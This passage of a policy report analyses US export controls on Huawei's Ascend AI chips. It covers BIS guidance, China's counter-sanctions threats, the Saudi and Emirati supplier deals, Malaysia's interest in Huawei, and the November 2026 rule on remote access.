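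Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials have also gone further in talks with industry groups than the agency has in print, saying they would see a problem with most activities connected with these chips. In their view, a company could face enforcement for exporting a part that someone else will build into an Ascend server, or for updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since a company that exports a power supply isn't obviously using or servicing the chip in the same server, and wants BIS to publish its reasoning.

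Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule replaced much else but kept the main legal basis for this risk, which is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### "Anywhere in the world"

Most people learned of the guidance from a blunter Commerce Department press statement, which said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Within days, the department changed the statement to refer only to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including some Ascend models, according to The Japan Times.

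The new wording changed a statement that users were breaking the law into a warning that they might be. It was also closer to the guidance, in which BIS had written that using the chips "risks violating" the rules. But the change did little to reduce the legal risk for foreign users, such as a company in Jakarta, because the guidance stayed in force and still applied to people abroad.

The timing suggests a diplomatic reason for the softer version. Lim (2025) reported in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* that the United States and China had just agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs on each other's goods, and that Beijing accused Washington of undermining the agreement. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the rewording had left the substance unchanged, and legally that was correct.

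### Whether the guidance covers the 950 series

Huawei's 950 chips are not on the May 2025 list because Huawei announced them later that year. But BIS described the list as illustrative, and the guidance covers every chip from a Chinese designer that meets the performance thresholds in export-control code 3A090, wherever it is made.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is also covered if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, according to the law firm Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The Ascend 950 has a TPP of roughly 7,900, about half that of an H100. Its true TPP would have to be nearly 40% lower than this estimate to fall below 4,800.

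The 950 series is therefore almost certainly covered. Huawei advertises its performance, so a buyer who claimed not to have known that an unnamed chip exceeded the limit would have a poor defence. Buyers don't avoid the legal risk by choosing the 950 over the 910C, or by mixing new chips with old 910Bs as in Huawei's offer to Egypt.

### China's threat against companies that comply

On 21 May 2025, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry responded that anyone who implemented the American measures or helped enforce them could be breaking Chinese law and "shall bear corresponding legal liabilities" (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). The ministry accused Washington of trying to ban the chips worldwide on a "so-called presumption of violation" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*).

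The threat relies mainly on Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids anyone to carry out, or assist in carrying out, a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies. Officials can summon an offender and order it to correct its conduct, and the injured Chinese company can sue for damages in China. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* notes that the law doesn't define "assisting" and offers no waiver. Even a contract clause requiring a supplier to follow the American guidance might count as assisting.

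Suppose a Singaporean cloud company with an office in Shanghai has ordered 500 Ascend chips. It can't clearly satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. If it installs the chips, BIS could accuse it of violating General Prohibition 10. If it cancels the order and cites the guidance as its reason, Huawei could sue it in China.

Most buyers face less difficulty, because no Chinese law requires a foreign company to buy Ascend chips. A company that chooses Nvidia because its software runs on CUDA isn't enforcing an American measure. The conflict mainly affects companies that have already signed a contract and have staff, assets or customers in China. A Brazilian hospital network with none of these faces little legal risk from a Chinese court.

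China had rarely enforced Article 12 when it made the threat. Geopolitechs reported only one public case, in which a Chinese supplier sued in China after a European company refused to pay it nearly 100 million yuan because of American sanctions. The European company had to obtain an American licence and pay. This outcome is less alarming than the threat suggests, because the company complied with Chinese law by getting American permission.

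In May 2026, Beijing forbade Chinese companies, and foreign companies' subsidiaries in China, to comply with American sanctions on five oil refineries. Two weeks later, it used a new regulation, State Council Order 835, against a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. According to the law firm Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), Order 835 arguably applies to people outside China. Neither case concerned Ascend, but both give companies more reason to take the 2025 threat seriously.

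The Chinese threat also gives companies that avoid Ascend because of the American guidance a good reason not to admit it, so the lack of public statements is poor evidence that the guidance had no effect.

### The enforcement record

There appears to be no public case of the United States punishing a foreign company or government for using Ascend chips. This may be largely because there have been so few targets. As of August 2026, nobody had confirmed a completed Ascend export, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026). The big users are in China, where BIS has little power to investigate or collect a fine.

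BIS punishes foreign companies that sell to Huawei. In 2023 it fined Seagate, a maker of computer storage, $300 million for unlicensed sales. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for 109 violations. The penalty was exactly half the value of the sensors and software it had sold to Huawei (BIS, 2026). Bosch had reported itself and cooperated. David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, said the case should be "a warning to embrace compliance".

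The Bosch case shows that BIS will apply the foreign direct product rule to ordinary goods made in Europe, but it is weaker evidence about enforcement against Ascend users. Bosch was supplying a company on the Entity List, which is easier to prove than receiving a chip that someone else made illegally. Bosch also had a great deal to lose in the United States, while a ministry with no American assets could probably ignore a fine.

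Even a private company may have more to lose from being refused BIS licences than from a fine. Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 Ascend 950DTs for $35 million. A penalty at Bosch's rate would be $17.5 million, though a company that hadn't reported itself might well pay more. If the chance of that penalty were 5%, the expected cost would be $875,000, or 2.5% of the price of the chips. If the same company expected to earn $200 million from Nvidia chips that still need a BIS licence, a 5% chance of losing those earnings would have an expected cost of $10 million. The probabilities are invented, but for any company with large orders for American chips, losing the licences is likely to be a much bigger risk than the fine.

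BIS would also have to find out about the chips. Ascend chips don't support American location checks, so officials would depend on tenders, press reports, informants and intelligence. A private company with a few racks would be harder to find this way than a government that announces a national AI project.

### Licences, suppliers and banks

Washington can put pressure on an Ascend buyer without bringing a case. Exports of Nvidia chips to Egypt, Malaysia, Brazil and many other countries now need a licence. An official who disapproves of a country's Huawei project can delay licence applications for Nvidia chips going there. The applicant might never learn the reason, and the delay wouldn't appear in any list of penalties.

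BIS also warned in the November rule that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule, and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. The warning covers evasion of the limits on American chips, including remote access by Chinese companies, not the use of Ascend. But a government already worried about those measures has less reason to start another dispute with BIS over Ascend.

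An Ascend buyer may also have trouble with its other suppliers. A data centre needs storage, network equipment, cooling and software, some of it American. Lichtenbaum advises companies to consider finding out whether customers have Chinese AI chips on which their products might be used. If BIS's broad interpretation holds, a cautious American software company may decline to support an Ascend system, even if its lawyers doubt the interpretation. The Russian aircraft depended heavily on foreign companies for service, whereas an Ascend cluster depends mostly on Huawei, which has adjusted to years of American sanctions.

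Financing is also forbidden. In *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, the law firm Freshfields interprets the guidance as covering both direct and indirect involvement in a deal. An international bank that needs access to the American financial system would have good reason to refuse a loan for Ascend chips, because it could lose far more than it would earn in fees. A Chinese state bank lending in yuan would be much less exposed, so the restriction may push buyers towards Chinese finance instead of stopping the purchase.

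The wish to keep US goodwill is the least formal of these pressures, and perhaps the only one with a visible result so far. Malaysia backed away from a Huawei project in 2025 after the White House raised concerns, though it faced no known penalty. By September 2026 it was considering Ascend again. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that no government had openly defied the guidance by then.

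### Whether the warning helps Huawei

The guidance could also backfire by pushing buyers toward Huawei. A government that already resents asking Washington for Nvidia chips is now supposed to ask about Chinese ones as well, which Stan describes as the United States regulating a transaction between two other countries. A buyer that wants independence from American decisions might conclude that it needs a supplier whose business Washington can't stop, and Huawei has stayed in business through seven years of sanctions.

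American law applies to Huawei's chips, though the United States largely cannot enforce it. To avoid the law, a buyer would need chips from a factory with no American-derived equipment, and no advanced factory fits that description. The guidance adds to the many reasons China already had to build such a factory.

The usual reply to the objection is that most buyers still need American chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The sovereign AI project it may use Huawei chips for is worth about $494 million, or about 0.5% of that. Even a small chance of losing access to Nvidia chips would outweigh the benefit of using Huawei's. When Washington put seven companies on the Entity List in November 2026, Malaysia urged its data centres to cut ties with them (Goh, *US AI chip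 blacklist*, 2026).

The reply is persuasive for Malaysia but much less so for a country with few American chips and little prospect of getting more. The Next Web reports that an American programme to promote AI exports to developing countries had produced no deals after more than a year. Washington could take little away from a ministry there that wants to run a single model, and the ministry could switch fairly easily. A neocloud with large Nvidia orders has far more to lose.

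The United States can also weaken the deterrent by denying a country American chips, because BIS cannot threaten to withhold chips that a buyer does not expect to receive. A country that Washington has already refused has less to lose by buying from Huawei than one that receives Nvidia chips with a location check.

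## How Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates chose their suppliers

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted hundreds of thousands of American chips, so they had more to lose than most countries by buying from Huawei. Both chose American suppliers and accepted conditions that look more demanding than a location check. Their choices count against the market-share argument, but how much depends on whether Huawei could have supplied them instead.

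### G42's break with Huawei

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that runs data centres in the Middle East and elsewhere, used to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers. Huawei had sold it servers and other data-centre equipment, according to Fortune (2023). G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

In November 2023 the New York Times reported on these Chinese ties and American officials' fear that advanced AI technology and Americans' genetic data could leak through G42. The American licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE took effect the same month. Weeks later G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced the company would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times.

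G42 probably cut its Chinese ties in stages. Fortune reports that it stopped new purchases, which could leave old equipment running for years. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a gradual phase-out that followed talks between the two governments, and adds that G42's $10 billion investment arm sold all its holdings in China. The German broadcaster DW cites an International Institute for Strategic Studies report that the UAE cut all AI ties with China in 2023. That claim seems too strong, because the Chinese search company Baidu signed research partnerships with Emirati organisations that year.

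In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud (Fortune, 2024). Two months later, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

Contrary to the market-share argument, G42 left Huawei after Washington tightened its controls, apparently because American officials and companies made clear that better access depended on it. But G42 wasn't giving up much. Tom's Hardware reported Xiao as saying that Huawei could hardly offer the company better hardware, and G42 already had a multibillion-dollar deal with Cerebras, an American chip designer.

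### The 2025 agreements

The agreements that followed were far larger. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments unveiled plans for a ten-square-mile, 5-gigawatt AI campus. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the campus could run about 2.5 million chips.

G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to tighten the checks on who could use the chips. They reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. One gigawatt was to become Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

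The campus agreement is a considerable concession for a country that wants sovereign AI. The machines are on Emirati soil, but American companies will use much of the capacity, and Washington has a say in who else can use it. The agreement restricts what the UAE can do with the chips, which goes further than a location signal that would show outsiders roughly where they are.

Saudi Arabia made its agreements through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse* describes Humain and AMD's plan to invest up to $10 billion in data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that the Saudi and Emirati deals together covered well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years.

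### What the Commerce Department authorised

The chips still needed American licences. The first large approvals for G42 and Humain came on 19 November 2025, six months after the campus ceremony.

In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department approved purchases of "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to share that number. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that each company would get the full amount. That would give each company the computing power of about 133,000 H100s.

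The 35,000 chips would need only about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus's capacity. American cloud companies can obtain their own licences for the parts of the campus they use, but G42 will need many more approvals to own a large share of the chips, so Washington keeps its leverage after the first shipment.

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the two companies and would monitor. Commerce didn't list the requirements, and the people who spoke to Hawkins declined to describe them. The requirements may or may not include location verification, so the Gulf deals aren't proof that buyers accept checks built into chips.

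Commerce also didn't mention Huawei or China. It justified the approvals as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance" and support exports of American technology. The unpublished terms could include a ban on Huawei equipment, which is plausible given G42's earlier break, but the department's text doesn't show one.

One licence condition became public later. Humain agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models (the most capable ones) on its computers, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain may still offer openly published Chinese models to its customers, and it has commissioned an Arabic-language model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. A Saudi company can therefore use Chinese AI on American chips, so the kingdom gains some independence from American AI companies without buying Ascend chips.

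*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) called the authorisation a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership" and listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories. An ambassador is unlikely to criticise the terms in public, so the statement is poor evidence of how much the UAE government minds them. It does suggest that the government saw the conditions as part of a wider bargain. A buyer facing a compulsory check with nothing in return might not see them that way.

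### Deliveries in 2026

*UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that the UAE had received its first Nvidia shipment by June 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has since finished two buildings that will hold the campus's first 200 megawatts of computing capacity and is now testing them.

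In Saudi Arabia, AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. BIS must have licensed these chips, either under the November authorisation or separately. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts in October. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of those megawatts.

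Humain is building partly for American tenants, who have no use for Ascend chips and would face serious legal trouble for using them. Huawei's systems would therefore have been useless for that part of Humain's business, however good they were.

### Huawei's offers in 2025

Huawei approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand in the summer of 2025. It offered the Ascend 910B, an older chip than the 910C it was selling in China. The Jerusalem Post reported in July that the quantities were in the low thousands and that Huawei had not completed a sale. Potential buyers in the UAE had shown no interest, and the state of the talks in Thailand was unclear.

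Huawei's offer was tiny compared with the American approvals. The 910C is roughly two 910Bs in one package, so a 910B is worth at most about 0.4 of an H100. An order of 3,000 910Bs would therefore equal at most about 1,200 H100s, less than 1% of what Commerce authorised for G42 alone.

Huawei also offered remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 in China, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025). A foreign company could use it to try the better 910C, but would have to send its data to China, as with any Ascend rented from there.

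When Huawei was offering its chips in July 2025, both Gulf states had signed American deals but were still waiting for Washington to grant their large authorisations. If licensing delays easily pushed buyers to Huawei, one might expect at least a trial order. However, BIS had warned about Ascend chips only two months earlier, and a company with a licence application for tens of thousands of Nvidia chips would have been reckless to risk it for a few thousand 910Bs.

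### Chinese cloud, smart-city and surveillance deals

Neither country avoids Chinese technology in general. The China Tracker, a database run by the Arabic-language broadcaster Alhurra, lists dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and the two countries (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Huawei signed one with Saudi Arabia in 2020 to develop AI that reads Arabic script and understands Arabic speech. Alibaba's cloud company works on Saudi smart-city projects, which use sensors and cameras to manage things like traffic. SenseTime, a Hong Kong company known for facial recognition, supplied AI systems for a Saudi entertainment festival.

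Lee concludes that Chinese involvement in the region is broader than it is deep. The largest Chinese contract with a published value is a $206 million SenseTime joint venture from 2022. At about $40,000 each, the 35,000 chips that the US Commerce Department approved for one company would cost $1.4 billion, nearly seven times as much.

A count of agreements is a crude measure, though, because it gives a research partnership the same weight as a data centre and includes deals that companies may never carry out. Many of the terms are secret, so the largest contract could be worth more than $206 million. Alhurra has long depended on American government funding, which is a reason to treat its broader judgements with some care, but its examples are specific enough to check.

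Few of these projects compete with a large Nvidia cluster, and the most likely exceptions are in cloud computing. Huawei has cloud data centres in Riyadh, according to Alhurra's *Digital Dead Heat in the Desert*, and Tencent's cloud company has a Saudi licence to serve government and financial customers. Tencent can't easily get advanced Nvidia chips abroad, so it may have a reason to install Chinese ones if its Saudi customers want AI computing, even though no Saudi buyer has turned down Nvidia.

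The telecoms market is a less encouraging comparison for Washington. The Biden administration pressed allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, but it had less success in the Middle East than in Europe, so Gulf governments evidently don't reject Huawei simply because Washington asks them to. Howard Shatz, an economist at RAND, an American research institute, told Alhurra that Chinese equipment is cheap, works "well, or at least well enough", and comes with few non-economic commitments. He was discussing smart cities, but Huawei's AI chips could appeal for the same reasons if they became good enough and plentiful enough.

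### Better chips or no alternative

Gulf buyers may have accepted American conditions because Nvidia's and AMD's chips are much better than Huawei's, or because Huawei had so little to sell. Both explanations fit the choices G42 and Humain made, but they have different implications for location checks. If quality was the reason, checks should reduce sales only slightly while the performance gap lasts. If supply was the reason, buyers could become much harder to keep once Huawei has chips to spare, even if those chips are still slower.

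Huawei clearly could not supply enough chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to switch to it completely. To match the two November authorisations, it would have to send the Gulf about 30% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026. Saudi and Emirati officials therefore did not have to choose between 35,000 GB300s and an equivalent number of Ascends.

But a shortage doesn't explain why Emirati buyers showed no interest in the small batch that Huawei offered. A buyer that wanted Ascend chips and couldn't get enough would normally take a few thousand and ask for more. The lack of interest suggests that buyers doubted the chips' quality or feared losing American licences. Xiao's account combines the two, since having to choose between suppliers is only a problem if one has something the other can't provide.

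Some future events would separate the explanations better:

| Event | If quality decided the matter | If supply decided it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei guarantees early delivery of 100,000 Ascends | Gulf buyers still decline | Some buy |
| Huawei's chips nearly match Nvidia's but remain scarce | Buyers resist American conditions more | Little changes |
| Huawei offers slower chips at a deep discount, in quantity | Few buy | Many buy for simple uses |

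Washington won't promise not to punish buyers of Ascend chips by withholding licences, so a refusal to buy them could always reflect fear of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead of a judgement about the chips. Small buyers that don't expect to need American licences, such as a city government that wants one system to run an Arabic chatbot, may provide the best evidence of how buyers judge the chips.

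Humain's purchases could also provide evidence about how location checks affect sales, even if it buys nothing from Huawei. Humain rents out computing power, so Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence may well apply to it. It also uses AMD chips. If it moved orders from Nvidia to AMD and cited the monitoring as the reason, that would show that a supplier can lose sales by requiring a check, even though Huawei would gain nothing and the United States would lose no market share.

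### Licensing delays and the war with Iran

About a year passed between the May 2025 agreements and the first Nvidia shipment that Combs reports. Neither government is known to have ordered Huawei Ascend chips in response to the delay. Both were rich enough to wait, and they had reason to expect approval because Washington had publicly celebrated the deals. A poorer buyer with less assurance of approval might not wait as long.

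The war with Iran changed the building plans more than the choice of supplier. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and their services were still disrupted in September (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map beside an air base that American forces use.

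By September the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt plan, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Stan describes a network of smaller sites across the country, with air defences and perhaps some facilities underground. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

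Some caution about the pace of building predated the war. Just Security notes that Saudi officials had started to emphasise applications over training new models, and that the UAE's AI minister had spoken against building "blindly" ahead of demand. A slower expansion after March is therefore not necessarily a result of the war. The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* also reports that OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and Iranian missiles are very unlikely to be the main reason for that.

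The war gave Gulf governments a new reason to worry about relying on American technology. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that Iran cited American support for the region's AI industry to justify attacking data centres. Iran might be more hesitant to bomb a site full of Chinese equipment, since China is an important partner. But Humain expanded its Nvidia deal in October and G42 kept building, so neither company seems to have concluded that Chinese equipment would be safer.

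Splitting up the campus would give inspectors more sites to visit, so a signal that narrows down where the chips are would save them more work. The split could also make location checks less welcome, because a government that is hiding its most sensitive computers inside mountains will be more careful about who keeps a record of where they are.

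## How Malaysia and its neighbours have responded to American limits

Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips without an American licence until 19 November 2026, whereas Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed one since 2023. Yet Malaysian officials twice considered running a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, while buyers in the UAE showed no interest in Huawei's small offer. This suggests that licensing was not the main reason buyers turned to Huawei.

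### The announcement and retreat of May 2025

On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced that the country would be the first to run servers with Ascend chips on a national scale. Malaysia would install 3,000 units by 2026, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek would provide one of its models. BIS had issued its warning about Ascend chips six days earlier.

The same day, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, cited the plan as a sign that China had begun exporting complete AI systems. The next day Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei and gave no reason. Malaysia's trade ministry then described the system as a private company's project, and Huawei denied having sold any Ascend chips in the country.

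The speed of the retreat is good evidence that Malaysian officials cared about American disapproval, but weaker evidence that Washington stopped a sale, because there may have been no firm order to cancel.

American limits also don't easily explain the plan. Malaysia's access to American chips was improving when Teo announced it in May 2025. The country needed no licence for Nvidia chips, and BIS had just abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped its purchases. The planners may have started work while the cap was still due to take effect, however, so fear of a shortage could have played some part.

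### Malaysia's permit rule

Over the next two months Malaysia moved closer to Washington. In early July 2025, press reports described a draft American rule that would restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July the trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through it to another country.

The ministry relied on a clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export-control law, that covers goods not on the control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping such goods if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse them.

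Smugglers probably wouldn't apply for the permit, and the rule produces no regular evidence of where the chips are, so its main use is to let prosecutors charge smugglers after they are caught. The rule also applies only to chips that leave Malaysia, so it did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Johor.

Sixteen months later, BIS put Malaysia on the list of countries that need a licence, citing the risk of diversion. Malaysia had taken on some of the work of American export control and got no visible exemption in return. Other governments may remember this if Washington offers them better access in exchange for accepting location checks. BIS could reasonably answer that a permit requirement is much weaker evidence of where chips are than a signed reply from each chip.

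### The 2026 plan to use the Ascend 910C

By September 2026, Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei again. The government was seriously evaluating the Ascend 910C as the main chip for a sovereign AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* (2026). Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecoms company, manages the project (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*).

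The information came from unnamed people, who did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. The prime minister's office, the digital ministry and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment. Malaysia had announced no supplier by 8 September (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*) and does not appear to have announced one since. A purchase would make Malaysia's government the first known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. The plan is still under discussion, however, and a government that wants better terms from Nvidia or Washington could benefit from publicising its talks with Huawei.

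Malaysia was considering the 910C because Huawei's newer 950 series was still in limited production. Similarly, Huawei offered the 910B in the Gulf in 2025 while selling the 910C in China. Foreign customers seem to get the chip that Chinese customers want less, although the 910C had also sold out in China by late August.

The order would be large for Huawei but probably not impossible. If Malaysia spent half the budget on chips, it could buy about 6,200 of Nvidia's B300s at $40,000 each. Matching their computing power would take about 26,000 910Cs. That is 6% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and about a third of the 75,000 Ascends that, on a generous estimate, Huawei could send to all foreign customers. Malaysia might well settle for a smaller system.

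The system could be harder to expand later. The 910C needs foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to run out this year. A second phase in 2028 would probably have to use a different Ascend chip, so Telekom Malaysia's engineers would need to maintain two kinds of hardware and check that their models ran properly on both.

### Why Malaysia might want Huawei's chips

Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds cannot explain Malaysia's interest, because Nvidia announced it on 30 November 2026, 18 months after Teo's speech and nearly three months after the news of the 910C plan. Malaysian officials could have foreseen compulsory checks, as Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act since May 2025. But the people who described the project talked about data and commerce, and none is known to have mentioned location checks.

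The project's stated purpose is to give Malaysia more control over national data. That is a good reason for a government to own its computers rather than rent them from an American cloud company, which American law can compel to hand over data it stores abroad. It is a weaker reason to prefer Huawei, because the data would also stay in the country if Telekom Malaysia ran Nvidia chips in its own building. Malaysian officials might still fear hidden access in American hardware, but Huawei's hardware carries a comparable risk from Beijing.

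Price is another possible reason. One person familiar with discussions in Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's administration told Bloomberg that the government regards the decision as "purely commercial". At $40,000, a B300 costs about $11,800 for each H100's worth of computing power. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's computing power, so it would have to cost less than about $9,400 to be better value than the B300. For running finished models, where memory bandwidth often matters more than computing power, it would be better value at any price below $16,000.

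Huawei's price for the 910C isn't public, but the 950PR, which has less computing power and half the memory bandwidth, costs about $11,000 in China. So Huawei is unlikely to beat Nvidia on computing power per dollar without a subsidy, though it might on memory bandwidth per dollar. It could also offer a cheap loan or free engineers. Whatever the terms, calling a purchase from Huawei "purely commercial" is convenient for Malaysia because it avoids presenting the purchase as a political choice.

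American supply cuts cannot be the direct cause either, since there were none in Malaysia in September 2026. Fear of future cuts is a more plausible cause. In less than two years, Malaysia had seen Washington announce a national cap, cancel it, and reportedly draft another restriction. A government that expected more such changes might want one system that Washington could not interrupt, even if the chips were slower and no cheaper. The rules of November 2026 made this fear look well founded. Of the possible explanations, this one best supports the market-share argument.

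Malaysia has diplomatic reasons both for and against using Huawei systems. Southeast Asia appeals to investors partly because it is willing to do business with both Washington and Beijing (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). Using a Huawei system for the government and American chips in commercial data centres would suit that policy. Anwar has also said that Malaysia doesn't want to be only a consumer of foreign technology, and the government is encouraging local telecoms companies to propose wider AI projects with foreign partners. Huawei might win such a partnership by offering training and local work that Nvidia doesn't. But using Huawei's system would openly defy an American warning about the 910C, and Malaysia backed down over Huawei within a day in 2025.

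On the available evidence, Malaysia wants a sovereign system so that it can control its data. The likeliest reason for choosing Huawei to supply it is to hedge against Washington, perhaps helped by generous terms. American policy would then be part of the cause, through repeated threats to limit sales, since Malaysia's interest began before any limit or compulsory check applied to it.

### Chinese subsidiaries and the guidance of May 2026

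Chinese companies were using Nvidia's chips in Malaysia while the country considered Huawei's. American rules treated these companies differently depending on whether they owned or rented the chips.

From November 2023, a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance needed a licence to receive advanced chips, but an ordinary Malaysian company did not. The Diffusion Rule confused this in January 2025 by moving the requirement for the more powerful chips out of its original section, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. After BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could argue that the requirement had lapsed too.

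BIS rejected that argument on 31 May 2026. Its guidance confirmed that the 2023 requirement remained "in full force", in the words of *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). ("D:5" is BIS's label for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.)

The guidance changed little for a Malaysian operator that owned its chips and rented them to ByteDance, because BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing still allowed the rental. The guidance made renting more attractive to companies that had thought the rule was suspended.

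### What Washington imposed in November 2026

The November rule covers both rented and smuggled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 15 November, four days before it took effect, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

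The rule includes a new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so a Malaysian operator may need a licence to sell its used H100s to another company in Malaysia. BIS justifies the requirement by citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion" and lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

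The remote-access part applies worldwide, to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. A data centre that was below the limit when it bought its chips needs a licence before exceeding it, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. A supplier can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server because, according to Morrison Foerster, the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content doesn't apply.

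For chips in Johor, the combined effect is roughly this:

| Who receives the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An American cloud company without large Chinese tenants | No licence | No licence, but reports to BIS |
| A Malaysian ministry | No licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian operator renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No licence, under BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing | Licence |
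| An American operator renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No licence, under the same advice | Licence |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | Licence | Licence |

BIS will consider applications under the remote-access part case by case. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details, so data centres may have to apply before they know what the final rule requires.

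### Why Nvidia halted shipments

Within a week, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with Nvidia's chips, told buyers that Nvidia would not release their orders. The Financial Times first reported the halt on 26 November, citing three people, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

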